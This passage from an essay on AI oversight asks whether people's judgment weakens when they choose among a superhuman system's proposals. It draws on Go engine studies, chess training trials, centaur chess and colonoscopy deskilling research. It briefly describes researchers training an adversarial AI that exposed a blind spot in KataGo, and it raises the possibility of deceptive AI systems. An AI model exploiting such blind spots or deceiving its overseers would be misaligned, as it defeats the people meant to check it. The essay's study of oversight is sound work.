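If living with a far better judge weakened people's own judgment, professional games should have got worse. Their openings got better.

### Grading 5.8 million moves

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used the same method to grade 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For each position, they had KataGo, a free Go engine, pick its best move. They compared the chance of winning after that move with the chance after the professional's move. If the engine's move gives a 55 percent chance and the professional's gives 52 percent, the professional has given up three percentage points, and the move scores 97 out of 100.

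The average score hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. The researchers adjusted for who was playing, so an influx of stronger newcomers doesn't explain the rise.

Shin and colleagues think new ideas played a part. They defined the novel move in each game as the first one that departed from every sequence of moves in their database. After 2016, players made the novel move earlier, and their novel moves improved more than their other moves did. The table shows the estimates, in percentage points of winning chance, relative to an ordinary move before AI.

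| Kind of move | Before superhuman AI | After superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| The novel move | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

Before AI, departing from known play usually hurt a player's position. Afterwards it did almost no harm. But each game has only one novel move, and the study covers the first 60 moves of each game, so novel moves account for only about 3 percent of the total gain. The other moves include both well-known opening moves and every move after the novel one, when the position is also new. The figures show that professionals became better at departing from tradition, but they don't establish that this caused their overall improvement.

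### Whether players had memorised the engine's moves

A player who had memorised the engine's openings would score well without being better at judging a position. Shin and colleagues tried to rule out memorisation as the explanation for the improvement. They removed every move that matched KataGo's first choice, about 40 percent of the total, and found that the remaining moves had still improved. They also looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from the engine's choice, which a memorised sequence wouldn't cover, and found that those had improved too.

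The researchers found that moves 21 to 50 also improved. By move 21, 99 percent of games have reached a sequence that nobody in the database had played before, so a player can't have memorised the best reply to the whole board. To make moves copied from engines less likely to count as new, they added 600,000 moves from games between engines to the database, dated just before the engines appeared. Players still seemed to depart from known sequences earlier than before.

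Shin and colleagues seem right to conclude that memorisation can't be the whole explanation, but their tests could miss a good deal of it. A board can be new as a whole even though one corner follows a sequence that both players have studied. A player might also remember the engine's second choice, or the first choice of a different engine, and the test would count either as the player's own idea. Players can also pick up an engine's habits, such as leaving a corner unfinished to play elsewhere, without copying any particular move, and this is hard to distinguish from learning to judge.

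The bigger gap in the evidence is that the study leaves out nearly three quarters of each game, since professional games last about 215 moves on average. An earlier analysis, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), compared human and engine moves further into the game. The distance between them was small in the opening and grew once the stones came into contact and fighting began. Most of the players' improvement was in the first 50 moves of a game.

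The data fit two explanations for the improvement in openings. One is that players memorised moves, which help in the opening, and that better judgment would have improved their middle game too. The other is that players did learn to judge better, but could reuse those lessons mainly in the opening, because openings resemble one another while a middle-game fight may never come up again.

*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* also found that professionals improved much more after they could run engines themselves than when they had only AlphaGo's games to study. Perhaps the improvement took time, but it may also have come from being able to try an idea, see the engine's rating and try another, which players couldn't do with game records. If so, overseers might learn more from an AI system they can question than from one that only gives them finished proposals.

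### Who improved, and by how much

In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) focused on the years around the first public release of a superhuman engine. They graded 749,190 moves by 1,241 professionals in 24,973 major games between 2015 and 2019. That is 30 moves a game, so this study too leaves out most of each game.

Before the release, the average move gave up 2.47 percentage points of winning chance compared with the engine's best. Afterwards the loss shrank by about 0.76 points, or roughly 30 percent, and play improved most early in the game. Players chose the engine's top move more often. They also made fewer errors that lost 10 points or more, and their worst mistake in a game became smaller. The drop in large errors is encouraging for oversight, since an overseer can often accept a decent option but must avoid approving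 a terrible one.

Professionals at every level improved, and the less skilled gained more from learning with an engine. Younger players improved more than older ones. Bainbridge feared the opposite for the next generation of plant operators, but young Go professionals still choose their moves without an engine whenever they compete.

An engine shows players how good a move is but not why. Choi and colleagues suggest that people learn from it by repeatedly comparing their own choice with the engine's and adjusting what they look for. This is good evidence that comparison with feedback can train judgment, although one of the moves compared is usually the player's own.

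### When the engine is also the examiner

All of these studies measure quality by an engine's ratings, so a player who imitates the engine improves by definition. This is less circular in Go than it sounds, because engines beat every human player and Choi and colleagues found that the better moves did help players win. But a professional can play a strong move by copying it without understanding why it is strong.

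Using an engine to grade professionals' moves is unreliable where the engine is wrong. In *go lives*, an interview with the American Go teacher Nate Morse, Lantz brings up a weakness in KataGo that researchers found by training another AI to play against it. KataGo misjudged whether stones could survive when one group surrounded another. Its developers have since trained it on such positions, but Morse thinks many subtler errors remain. If a professional had learned the same misjudgment from KataGo, grading their moves with KataGo would not have revealed it.

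If programmers learn what a good database design looks like from an AI system, and the same system marks their test, they could pick up its mistakes and appear to be improving. This would be a serious flaw in an exam for overseers. In Go, game results are a partial remedy, but they don't help much with comparisons over time, because when all professionals get better together, they still win half their games against one another.

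None of the studies has a comparison group of professionals who didn't use engines. The long plateau before 2016 makes it unlikely that the later gain was a coincidence, but it can't show how much of the gain came from engines and how much from other causes, such as professionals discussing the new ideas with each other.

### Fewer ways to play a corner

In Go, a joseki is a standard sequence of moves in a corner. Professionals have worked out hundreds of them, and a good one leaves both sides with about the same chance of winning. Another study by the same team, *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025), tracked the first eight alternating moves in each corner across 69,996 professional games from 2003 to 2021.

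For about 15 years, the four most popular sequences made up between 8 and 13 percent of play. After the first public engine came out, the top four's share rose to as much as 37 percent. The sum of every sequence's squared share of play, a standard measure of concentration, rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, which is equivalent to players going from using 200 sequences equally often to using 20. The sequence that became the most popular had almost never appeared before, and it soon accounted for nearly a fifth of play.

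The strongest players converged the most. In 2021 the ten most common opening sequences made up 66.8 percent of play among the top tenth of professionals and 52.6 percent among the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues think this is because an engine's suggestions come without explanations, so only the best players understand them well enough to handle the moves that follow. The best players may also have converged more because they have the most to lose from a slightly inferior opening.

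This could equally be a sign of mass copying or of good judgment, because people who judge well will agree on a sequence if it is better. The new sequences do leave the two sides more evenly matched, according to the engine. Players also spent less of their clock time on them and more on the later parts of the game, which they can't prepare in advance.

Convergence is more worrying in oversight than in Go. Five overseers who have all adopted the same system's preferences may offer little more protection than one, and they may all miss the same errors the system does.

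The disruption from AI looks small in Beheim's study of the first two moves of 118,348 games played between 1600 and 2024. The rules allow 16,902 different two-move openings, not counting mirror images and rotations, but players have used only 256, and eight account for 90 percent of games. Variety was lowest in 2012, before AlphaGo, and rose a little when the engines arrived. The mix of openings changed unusually fast in 2018, then the pace of change returned to its earlier level. Professionals in the early 1930s experimented far more, and players abandoned most of those experiments after the Second World War.

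These results can be reconciled. Players can start on the same two points as they did in 2010 and still continue differently in the corner. A slower pace of change also doesn't mean that players returned to old habits, since it would slow if everyone settled on new ones. Beheim does find that the main families of openings stayed the same. Engines trained through self-play, without any human games, arrived at openings people already used, so centuries of human trial and error had got a lot right.

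Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, take Beheim's findings as a warning against blaming AI for convergence. Go players had already merged from many small communities into a few large ones, and openings were growing more alike. This seems a fair account of the first two moves, but it fits the corner sequences less well, since their variety held steady until 2017 and then collapsed.

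### More complicated positions

The opening is the easiest part of the game to copy, so evidence from later in the game is especially valuable. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) examined a position's "tension", their term for how much a move in one place affects the rest of the board.

They treat each connected group of stones, and each area that either player might still win, as a point in a network. The link between points i and j has the weight:

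w = F × S × √(EᵢEⱼ) / 19

F shrinks as the distance between i and j grows. To calculate S, the researchers add a stone at random, use KataGo to predict how this changes each player's eventual control of i and j, and multiply the two changes. They repeat this many times and take the absolute value of the average, so S is large when control of i and j usually shifts toward the same player, or usually shifts toward opposite players. The E terms adjust for how exposed a group is to capture or how large a disputed area is. Tension is the largest eigenvalue of the table of weights, which grows when many strong links connect to one another.

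Suppose there are four groups on the board and every link between groups has a weight of 0.3. If the groups form two separate fights with two groups in each, the tension is 0.3. If all four are linked to one another, the tension is 0.9, even though each link is no stronger. In the second position, a player can't settle one group without disturbing the other three.

Professional games after 2016 had consistently higher tension than games from 2000 to 2015, close to the level in games played by Leela Zero, a superhuman engine. The difference extended into the middle of the game, so the players don't seem to have just memorised openings and then tried to keep things simple.

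Unskilled play can also produce high tension. Beginners create plenty of it by leaving weak groups everywhere, and random moves create more than professionals do. The rise in tension began after 2008, when Go programs were improving but couldn't yet match professionals, so engines may have sped up a change that had other causes. When a game was still close, human error rates kept climbing until late in the middle game, while eng error rates stayed low. Professionals have become more willing to enter complicated positions, but it is still unclear how much better they have become at judging them.

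### Studying from an answer key

Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that professionals now train every day by reproducing the moves engines suggest instead of developing their own style. Shin Jin-seo, the South Korean who tops the world rankings, picks the same move as the engine more than 37 percent of the time. In the data of Shin and colleagues, about 40 percent of all opening moves since 1950 matched KataGo's first choice, and most of those players had never seen a strong engine. Good players often choose the same move as a good engine because the move is good, so a match rate is weak evidence of copying. The two figures may not cover the same parts of the game, so they can't show that Shin Jin-seo copies less than his predecessors.

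Lee Sedol, who retired three years after losing to AlphaGo, dislikes how AI has changed Go. He told Michelle Kim of *MIT Technology Review* that he had learned Go as an art, and "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art." *Article* (2026), a post by the user towforce on a computer chess forum, quotes the interview. Kim also reports that even top players don't understand all of the engine's moves. A player who follows a move they don't understand may be lost as soon as the opponent does something unexpected.

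Morse is more cheerful, but he makes a similar distinction. He started playing after AlphaGo's victory but before any strong engine was publicly available. He would review a game, guess which move had gone wrong and try something else the next time. He finds that weaker players today are much too sure that a move is right if KataGo agrees with it. Some look at the answer before they have a question, so they have no idea of their own to test.

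Morse forms a theory before he checks the engine. He might expect a certain exchange to gain half a point. If KataGo shows that it loses three, he tries to work out why and revises the theory. This resembles the proposal by Mitchell and colleagues that overseers record their own decision first. If Morse is right, whether people learn from the engine may depend on whether they think before they look at its answer.

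The best players can sometimes spot the engine's mistakes. Morse says that when Shin Jin-seo comments on his championship games, he occasionally says he believes KataGo's recommended move is a mistake. An overseer of a superhuman system would need to make the same kind of judgment. Nobody seems to have counted how often Shin is right, and few other people could attempt to correct the engine.

At the opposite extreme, some amateurs let an engine choose their moves in online games, which Morse says is very common. They are cheating, but they also resemble an overseer who approves whatever the AI proposes. A strong move can look obvious once it is on the screen, and players can easily believe they would have found it themselves. The studies of professional games can't show how years of playing this way affect someone's judgment.

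### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo played three games against KataGo in South Korea with a two-stone handicap, meaning he placed two stones on the board before KataGo's first move. Morse estimates that this was worth about 18 points. According to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper Yangcheng Evening News, Shin had five hours for each game and then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns.

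Shin Jin-seo lost the first game. KataGo opened with a very unusual move, and according to Morse's account of a later interview, Shin took it to mean that the engine would set traps for him instead of playing the best moves. He played too cautiously, then felt he had to make up for it and started a fight in the centre, which went badly. He lost partly because he misjudged what kind of opponent he was facing. Overseers can misjudge an AI system in the same way, even when they know the subject well.

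In the second game he steered one corner into the flying knife, a long and notoriously difficult joseki. It uses up a lot of the board, which suits a player who is already ahead, and he had also memorised KataGo's answers to it. This is the clearest case of copying in the match, and it worked, but it covered only the opening of a 299-move game. He said afterwards that the pressure grew in the middle of the game and at one point he thought he was losing. He calmed down, found the right move and won by 4.5 points.

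He won the third game by 11.5 points, as the Chinese news site Guancha reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). This time he avoided fights and built solid territory. Morse notes that he gave back only about seven points of his starting advantage in the whole game, some of it on purpose to simplify the position.

The result surprised people who follow Go. Morse says that FineArt, a Chinese engine, wins about 90 percent of its casual online games against professionals when it gives them two stones. At that rate, a professional would win at least two games out of three only about 3 percent of the time. However, the online games allow a minute a move, while Shin Jin-seo had hours. The organisers also did not use the settings that make KataGo more aggressive when it gives a handicap. Morse thinks KataGo might have won the second game with them on.

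Points on the board decided the match, whereas the studies of move quality relied on an engine's evaluations. The match shows that someone who has spent years studying with engines can still think for himself in positions he couldn't have memorised, even against a superhuman opponent playing confusing moves. It can't show that engines made him better at this, because Lee Sedol didn't receive a two-stone handicap in 2016 and there is no earlier result to compare it with.

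Morse thinks humans still need a handicap because they are worse than AI at evaluating positions. In his view, Shin Jin-seo was at least as good as KataGo at working out what would follow from a move, but worse at deciding which of two resulting positions was better when both seemed to leave him ahead by seven or eight points. If Morse is right, evaluation is where top Go players are furthest behind. This is relevant to overseers because most arguments for selection-based oversight rest on the assumption that evaluation is the easy part.

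### Why a professional's week differs from an overseer's

A professional Go player makes more than 100 moves in an average tournament game, all of them alone. Before each one, the player has to think of possible moves, compare them and commit to one, with prize money at stake. After the game, players use the engine again. The rules of the game therefore require something close to what Bainbridge and Mitchell recommend, which is regular work without the machine, so no regulator had to impose it.

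Selection-based oversight has no such rule. An overseer who uses AI to propose database designs one day will probably use it the next day too, and may go months without producing or ranking designs unaided. In the database experiment proposed earlier, Go professionals would belong with the people who write their own designs, except that they also have a strong AI to learn from. The overseer is more like a professional who spent years playing only by picking from an engine's five best moves and then had to play a tournament without it, but no study has followed anyone like that.

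Go also differs in that an engine's suggestions are nearly always better than the player's own ideas, so a player who trusts them seldom learns anything false. An AI system that designs databases or plans research may make a brilliant proposal and then a wrong one, and its overseer often has nothing like a final score to help tell them apart.

The record in Go therefore counts against the strongest version of the erosion claim, that people's judgment decays merely because a better judge is available. It supports the narrower hope that people can learn a great deal from a superhuman system if they regularly have to do without it. An employer who wanted the same benefit would have to take the AI away for a good part of the week and find a way to grade what people did on their own.

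## What chess shows about learning from engines and choosing among their moves

Chess players have had machines to learn from since the 1970s, and they use them in more ways than Go players do. They can practise against a machine or have it comment on their moves. In some tournaments, they can also consult a machine during the game and choose among the moves it suggests. This is close to selection-based oversight, and the rules of professional Go forbid it.

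### A machine to practise against

The first commercial chess computer went on sale in the West in 1977. Players in the Soviet Union had almost no access to such machines until 1989, partly because a Western trade embargo kept out electronics. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka used this delay to measure how the machines affected people's chess.

Gaessler and Piezunka used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed. Comparing Western players only with their own results before 1977 would mix the machines' effect with general improvements in chess theory and teaching. Comparing them only with Soviet players would mix it with the many other differences between the two groups. If Western players gained 15 rating points over some period and Soviet players gained 4, the estimated effect of the machines is the difference of 11. This estimate is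 valid only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, so Gaessler and Piezunka checked the years when access was equal. They found no systematic difference between the groups before 1977. Western players then pulled ahead, and the gap closed again after 1989, when Soviet players could get the machines too.

The data cover 19,285 tournament players between 1970 and 2000. The estimated gain was small, about 11 Elo points, which raises a player's expected share of the points against an equal opponent from 50 to about 51.6 percent. But the estimate averages over all players who lived where chess computers were on sale, including those who never used one. In a 1987 survey of West German chess players, fewer than one in five owned a chess computer, although tournament players were probably more likely to buy one. If half of the tournament players practised with a machine,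 those who did would have gained about 22 points on average.

Other details suggest that the machines were the cause. The benefit went mainly to players weaker than the best machine on sale that year. It was larger in countries with few chess events, where human opponents were harder to find. Early machines opened the same way every time they had the white pieces, so people usually took white. Their moves later improved more clearly with white than with black, although the difference was too small to rule out chance.

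Training with chess computers helped players less when their opponents made bad mistakes. Gaessler and Piezunka looked at games between players from the two regions and counted a move as a blunder if it was among the worst tenth. Access to chess computers raised a player's chance of winning by 7.7 percentage points when the opponent didn't blunder, but by only 4.9 points when the opponent did. Players with access therefore gained less from an opponent's blunder than players without it. Gaessler and Piezunka think this is because a machine never gets tired or distracted, so people who practise against it rarely see the odd, isolated mistakes that humans make. Part of the difference may be arithmetical, since someone who already wins more often has less room to gain from a blunder.

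This matters for oversight because an overseer's main job is to notice bad proposals, and a good AI system provides few to practise on. Gaessler and Piezunka suggest that a training machine should blunder now and then to keep the human alert, much as Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an agent's output. Overseers have one advantage over these chess players, who practised against machines and then had to beat humans. An overseer practises on the system whose errors they need to catch, at least until a new version makes different ones.

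Chess programs have since become stronger than every human player, so even the best players can learn from them. *AI-powered mechanisms as judges* (2022), a paper on breaking ties in chess, reports that top players' errors appear to have decreased and that they arguably now play more like engines. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), four grandmasters, players with the highest title in chess, solved puzzles before and after studying ideas from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Their scores rose by 6 to 42 percentage points. There were so few puzzles that this probably means one to five more correct answers each. The study had no comparison group. It also counted AlphaZero's moves as the correct answers, so it has the same weakness as grading Go professionals with KataGo.

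### Help at the press of a button

Players facing a practice opponent must find their own moves. Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani tested what happens when players can also ask for the answer. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, reports that they recruited 216 chess-club members with at least a year of training, about half of them 18 or younger. For 12 weeks, alongside their usual coaching, the players trained at home on a special program against an engine set to their own level. They could earn bonuses of up to $150.

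According to Poulidis's own description of the program, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, both groups in the trial got an automatic alert when a position contained an important opportunity. The alert didn't show the move. Once the player had moved, the program either confirmed that they had found the best move or revealed the one they had missed and explained why it mattered. By that description, PYMNTS's *Wharton Study Finds Structured AI Improves Learning More Than On-Demand Help* is wrong to say that the two groups had the same overall amount of AI help and differed only in when they could get it.

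Both groups got this help, but one also had a button that revealed the best move whenever they wanted, along with the idea behind it and a suggested continuation.

The players who had the extra help learned less. In INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, Poulidis reports that the group without the button improved by 64 percent over the 12 weeks, and the group with it by 30 percent. The button group did better during training games but substantially worse when tested without AI. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* adds that the difference remained in tests weeks after the training ended.

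Neither group got worse, so this was slower learning and not deskilling. Glessmer points out that both groups improved more than club members who hadn't taken part, though people who sign up for extra training may be keener to begin with.

The harm came mainly from requests for help in positions that were difficult for the player but within reach. Asking for the answer in a trivial or hopelessly hard position made little difference. The button group also played 24 percent fewer training games. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, that alone would have cut the gain from 64 percent to about 49 percent. Learning less in each game would still have to account for a little over half of the shortfall.

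The players knew they were relying on the button too much. "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on," one of them told the researchers. Yet requests rose from about five a game in the first week to 11 in the last. Hamsa Bastani compares the button to a big jar of cookies in the kitchen cabinet. A click takes almost no effort and gets the player out of a difficult position immediately, while the harm builds slowly and shows only in later games. Many players also said that using the button made training feel less rewarding, which may be why they trained less.

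When the researchers asked what kind of training players would want in future, 40 percent of the button group chose no tips at all, the group's most common choice. Glessmer suspects they wanted to avoid the temptation. Players who had spent more hours a week on chess before the trial lost less from having the button, but they still lost something, and being a stronger player did not reduce the loss.

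These results change two steps in the argument that choosing erodes judgment. The players understood the problem and carried on anyway, so failing to notice the harm can't be the only reason people let it happen. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, people rely more on AI as their own skill declines, but these players' reliance doubled while they were getting better at chess. Habit and convenience can evidently increase reliance without any loss of skill.

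However, the button revealed only the best move, so the trial tested accepting answers, not choosing among alternatives. Glessmer also suggests that the temptation may be unusually strong in chess, where the engine's answer is clearly correct and leads to a clear win. An AI system that offered points to consider might be more like a fellow student's remark, which the learner still has to think through. Poulidis expects the risks to be greater outside chess, because other learners may be less motivated or know less about AI's limits. The trial can't show which of them is right.

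### Going over finished games

An engine can also give advice after a game, when the player has already made every decision alone. *Who Benefits from AI?* (Riedl and Bogert, 2024) studied this on Lichess, a free chess site where players can have the engine Stockfish grade every move of a finished game and show better ones. Magnus Carlsen, often considered the best player in history, could expect to score only about 12 points in 1,000 games against Stockfish.

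The study covers 403,010 games by 52,251 people. Lichess shows whether someone has requested analysis of a game, but not who. Riedl and Bogert therefore used games against bots, in which any request almost certainly came from the human player.

Players requested analysis after 21 percent of their wins and only 11 percent of their losses. In the raw data, this looks like a mistake, because players who had analysed more losses went on to play slightly more accurately, while those who had analysed more wins played slightly less accurately. In an earlier version of the paper, *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, Riedl and Bogert concluded that feedback on failures improves future performance and feedback on successes reduces it. The differences were tiny in any case. Accuracy averaged 88 out of 100, and analysing ten losses was associated with a rise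 of about half a point.

Riedl and Bogert no longer think the feedback caused these differences. People who study their defeats are probably more determined, and might have improved just as much without an engine. To separate the engine's effect from that of determination, they used two factors that influence whether someone uses the analysis but shouldn't otherwise affect how well they play. One was whether the player had ever used the feature before. The other was how many games other people analysed that day, which would fall if the service was down. After this correction, neither feedback on wins nor feedback on losses had an effect.

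The correction is also open to doubt, because determined players probably discover the feature sooner. The study does not establish whether reviewing games with an engine helps, and it gives no good reason to avoid reviewing wins.

Without the correction, players in the more skilled half improved about 1.8 times as much per analysed game as those in the less skilled half. By contrast, weaker players gained more from chess computers and from engines in professional Go. Riedl and Bogert point out that skilled players used the feedback more often and were more willing to look at their losses. If this explains the difference, leaving overseers to decide how to learn from an AI system may mostly benefit those who are already skilled.

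Openings also became more alike, as they did in Go. Players who had received more feedback were more likely to repeat an opening from their previous five games. To test whether the feedback was the cause, Riedl and Bogert compared the variety of openings across the site in the 15 days before and after each of 42 software updates. Variety fell after the 24 updates whose release notes mentioned analysis, rose after the other 18, and didn't change reliably around randomly chosen dates. This evidence is indirect, because an update that mentions analysis doesn't necessarily lead more people to use it. Riedl and Bogert also accept that players may partly be converging on better openings.

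### Picking from an engine's moves

In human-plus-engine tournaments, often called centaur chess, a player can consult an engine at any point before deciding what to play. At one such tournament in 2005, teams of humans and engines beat the strongest machines. Former world champion Garry Kasparov concluded that human strategy combined with a computer's tactical precision was overwhelming.

Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, compared 112 people's results in human-plus-engine or engine-only tournaments with their results in ordinary ones. In engine-only tournaments the engine plays by itself, but a person chooses it, adjusts its settings and prepares the databases it uses.

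| Tournament | Who decides the moves | Games drawn (%) | Does the player's ordinary rating predict the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | The player | 39 | Strongly |
| Human plus engine | The player, advised by an engine | 54 | Barely |
| Engine only | The engine | 77 | No detectable effect |

In ordinary games, a player whose rating was 183 points higher (one standard deviation) was about 22 percentage points more likely to win. When players had an engine's help, a higher rating in ordinary chess had no detectable effect on their chance of winning and only slightly reduced their risk of losing. The opponent's ordinary rating still affected the chance of winning, but only about a tenth as much as in ordinary chess. The engine's strength didn't predict the result, probably because anyone could get a good engine cheaply or for free.

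Players whose past record in human-plus-engine games was one standard deviation better were 7.6 percentage points more likely to win their next such game. So some people were consistently better at working with an engine, and skill at ordinary chess didn't give players that ability.

It isn't clear what these people were good at. Krakowski and colleagues mention choosing and tuning an engine, exploiting weaknesses in the opponent's engine, and picking up strategies from other players. They looked for an explanation of exactly how people add value in engine-only chess but found none, perhaps because players keep their methods secret. The skill sounds like what janus claimed to have learned from steering language models, which was mostly knowledge of how the machine behaves.

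Krakowski and colleagues conclude that skill with engines is unrelated, or even negatively related, to ordinary chess skill. The negative relationship appeared only in engine-only tournaments, where it rests on 84 observations and could be due to chance (p = 0.063). In the human-plus-engine format, where people choose the moves, they found no relationship. They followed the same players over time to see whether each got better with an engine when their own rating rose, but an experienced player's rating may not change enough to tell.

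The later departure of strong players from human-plus-engine tournaments doesn't explain the result. The average rating in those tournaments was 2,462 in 2005, almost the same as in the ordinary games, and had fallen to 1,928 by 2014. But Krakowski and colleagues got the same result when they used only the years from 2005 to 2008.

This is some of the best evidence available for people who want to protect how well the human and engine perform together, rather than how well the human performs alone. If ordinary chess skill hardly affects how well someone plays with an engine, losing some of it shouldn't matter much. The result is also a problem for the World Economic Forum's proposal to test whether overseers could still do the job alone. In these tournaments, such a test would have shown who could cope if the engine failed, but it would have given almost no indication of who played best with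 one.

But the engines had an average rating of 3,155, while the players averaged a little over 1,800. A player that much weaker can seldom improve on the engine's choice, and can do well by accepting nearly every move it suggests. Human knowledge should matter more when an AI system makes mistakes that a competent person could catch, or when it might be deceptive, which chess engines aren't. The 112 players were also all experienced enough to compete in official tournaments, so their results can't show how someone unable to judge chess moves without help would have done.

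If picking from an engine's moves uses a different skill from finding good moves alone, practising one may do little to maintain the other. This is a plausible reason to think choosing erodes judgment, but Krakowski and colleagues tested whether ordinary skill helps people play with an engine, not whether playing with an engine changes their ordinary skill. Many of the players also continued to play ordinary tournaments, which gave them regular practice without the engine.

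### When the engine leaves little to choose

Correspondence chess gives people much more time to choose. Opponents exchange moves over months or years, and the international federation lets them use engines. The final of its 32nd world championship began in June 2020 and ended in October 2022, with 50 days for every ten moves. According to *32nd ICCF WC statistics*, 119 of the 136 games were drawn. One player lost 13 of the 17 decisive games, and only four of the 120 games played without him had a winner.

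Draws have become more common as engines have improved. Figures from the Correspondence Chess League of America show that players drew 75 percent of the games in the 25th final and 93 percent in the 30th. According to *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Hans Berliner won the fifth championship, long before strong engines, with 12 more wins than losses and finished three points ahead of everyone else. Jon Edwards won the 32nd on a tie-break, with two wins and 14 draws.

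In *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023), Edwards describes his new opening ideas and long-term plans as "computer checked but human inspired and directed", and he doesn't think his computers won the tournament for him. He thinks engines are still weak at long-term planning when the structure of a position is fixed. This is the winner's own account, but the results support it a little. Each pair of players met once, so at least one of his two wins came against someone other than the player who lost 13 games.

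By his account, Edwards also came up with ideas himself and used the engine to check them, rather than only choosing among its proposals. This reverses the roles in selection-based oversight and gives the person the kind of practice that Bainbridge thought operators lost.

The draws also make it hard for players to learn from their results. A player who chooses well among the engine's moves and one who always accepts its first suggestion may both draw nearly all their games. Similarly, skilled and careless overseers of an AI system that is almost always right may get nearly the same results.

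## Whether experienced professionals get worse without the AI

Go and chess players still compete without an engine, so they regularly practice thinking alone. Doctors, pilots and accountants may not be required to work unaided, and researchers have tested or interviewed some of them after taking away software they were used to. Of the work studied, colonoscopy is the most similar to an overseer's.

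### Colonoscopy on days without the software

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large intestine and slowly withdraws it, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software analyses the same video and draws a box around anything that might be a growth. The doctor accepts or dismisses each box, much as an overseer approves or rejects a proposal. Unlike many overseers, the doctor also steers the camera and can spot growths that the software never marks.

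The usual measure of a doctor's performance in colonoscopy is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines this rate at four Polish centres that installed detection software in late 2021. The software switched on or off automatically by date, so doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience.

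The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the software arrived, leaving out each centre's first 100 examinations after installation. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 percent) before and 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) after. The 95 percent confidence interval for this fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true decline could be slight or more than a third of the original rate.

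On days when the software was on, the same doctors found adenomas in 186 of 734 examinations, or 25.3 percent. Earlier randomized trials found that such software raises the detection rate by about eight points, but these doctors did no better with it than they had before they started using it. The software may have made up for only half of what they had lost, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered the rates both with and without the software. Budzyń and colleagues favour the first explanation. They add that the earlier trials may have exaggerated the software's benefit, if using it on some days had already made the doctors worse on the days they worked without it.

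### What else could have lowered the rate

The later group of patients had more men (45 percent, up from 38), who tend to have more adenomas, and its median age was 59 instead of 62. These differences can't explain the result. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6 percent of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8 percent of younger ones, so for age alone to cause a six-point fall, the share of older patients would have had to drop by about 29 points. A three-year change in the median suggests a much smaller shift. After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower than in the earlier group.

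Differences that nobody recorded are harder to rule out. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres gave the freed appointments to people on their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. For more than a third of the patients examined without AI, the researchers didn't know the reason for the examination. Zhou (2025), a gastroenterologist at Stanford, thinks in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that some unmeasured difference between the groups probably remains. Zhou also points out that the study has no record of withdrawal time, which is how long the doctors spent looking. If they hurried more in the second period, they would have found fewer growths even with no loss of skill at recognising them.

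With only 19 doctors, a few can greatly affect the result. The five women did about a quarter of the examinations but account for about two thirds of the overall decline. Their detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, a drop that could be chance. The centre with the highest starting rate also had the largest fall. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which a group that has done unusually well, partly by luck, does less well the next time.

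Another objection is that some other measures didn't fall. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) note in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that the number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not decline significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. Among patients with at least one adenoma, the number per patient was also almost unchanged, at 1.91 before and 1.92 after.

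If doctors became slightly worse at spotting adenomas, that second number should fall too. Suppose 100 patients have adenomas, 50 of them with one and 50 with three, and a doctor who used to find every adenoma begins to miss a fifth of them at random. The doctor will find at least one adenoma in about 90 patients instead of 100, and the average number found in those patients will fall from 2.0 to 1.8. In Poland, doctors found adenomas in fewer patients, but found about as many as before in each patient who had any detected. This looks more like a change in the patients, or a number of careless examinations, than a slight loss of skill. But the measurement is too imprecise to settle this, because its confidence interval allows for a fall of up to 0.34 adenomas per patient.

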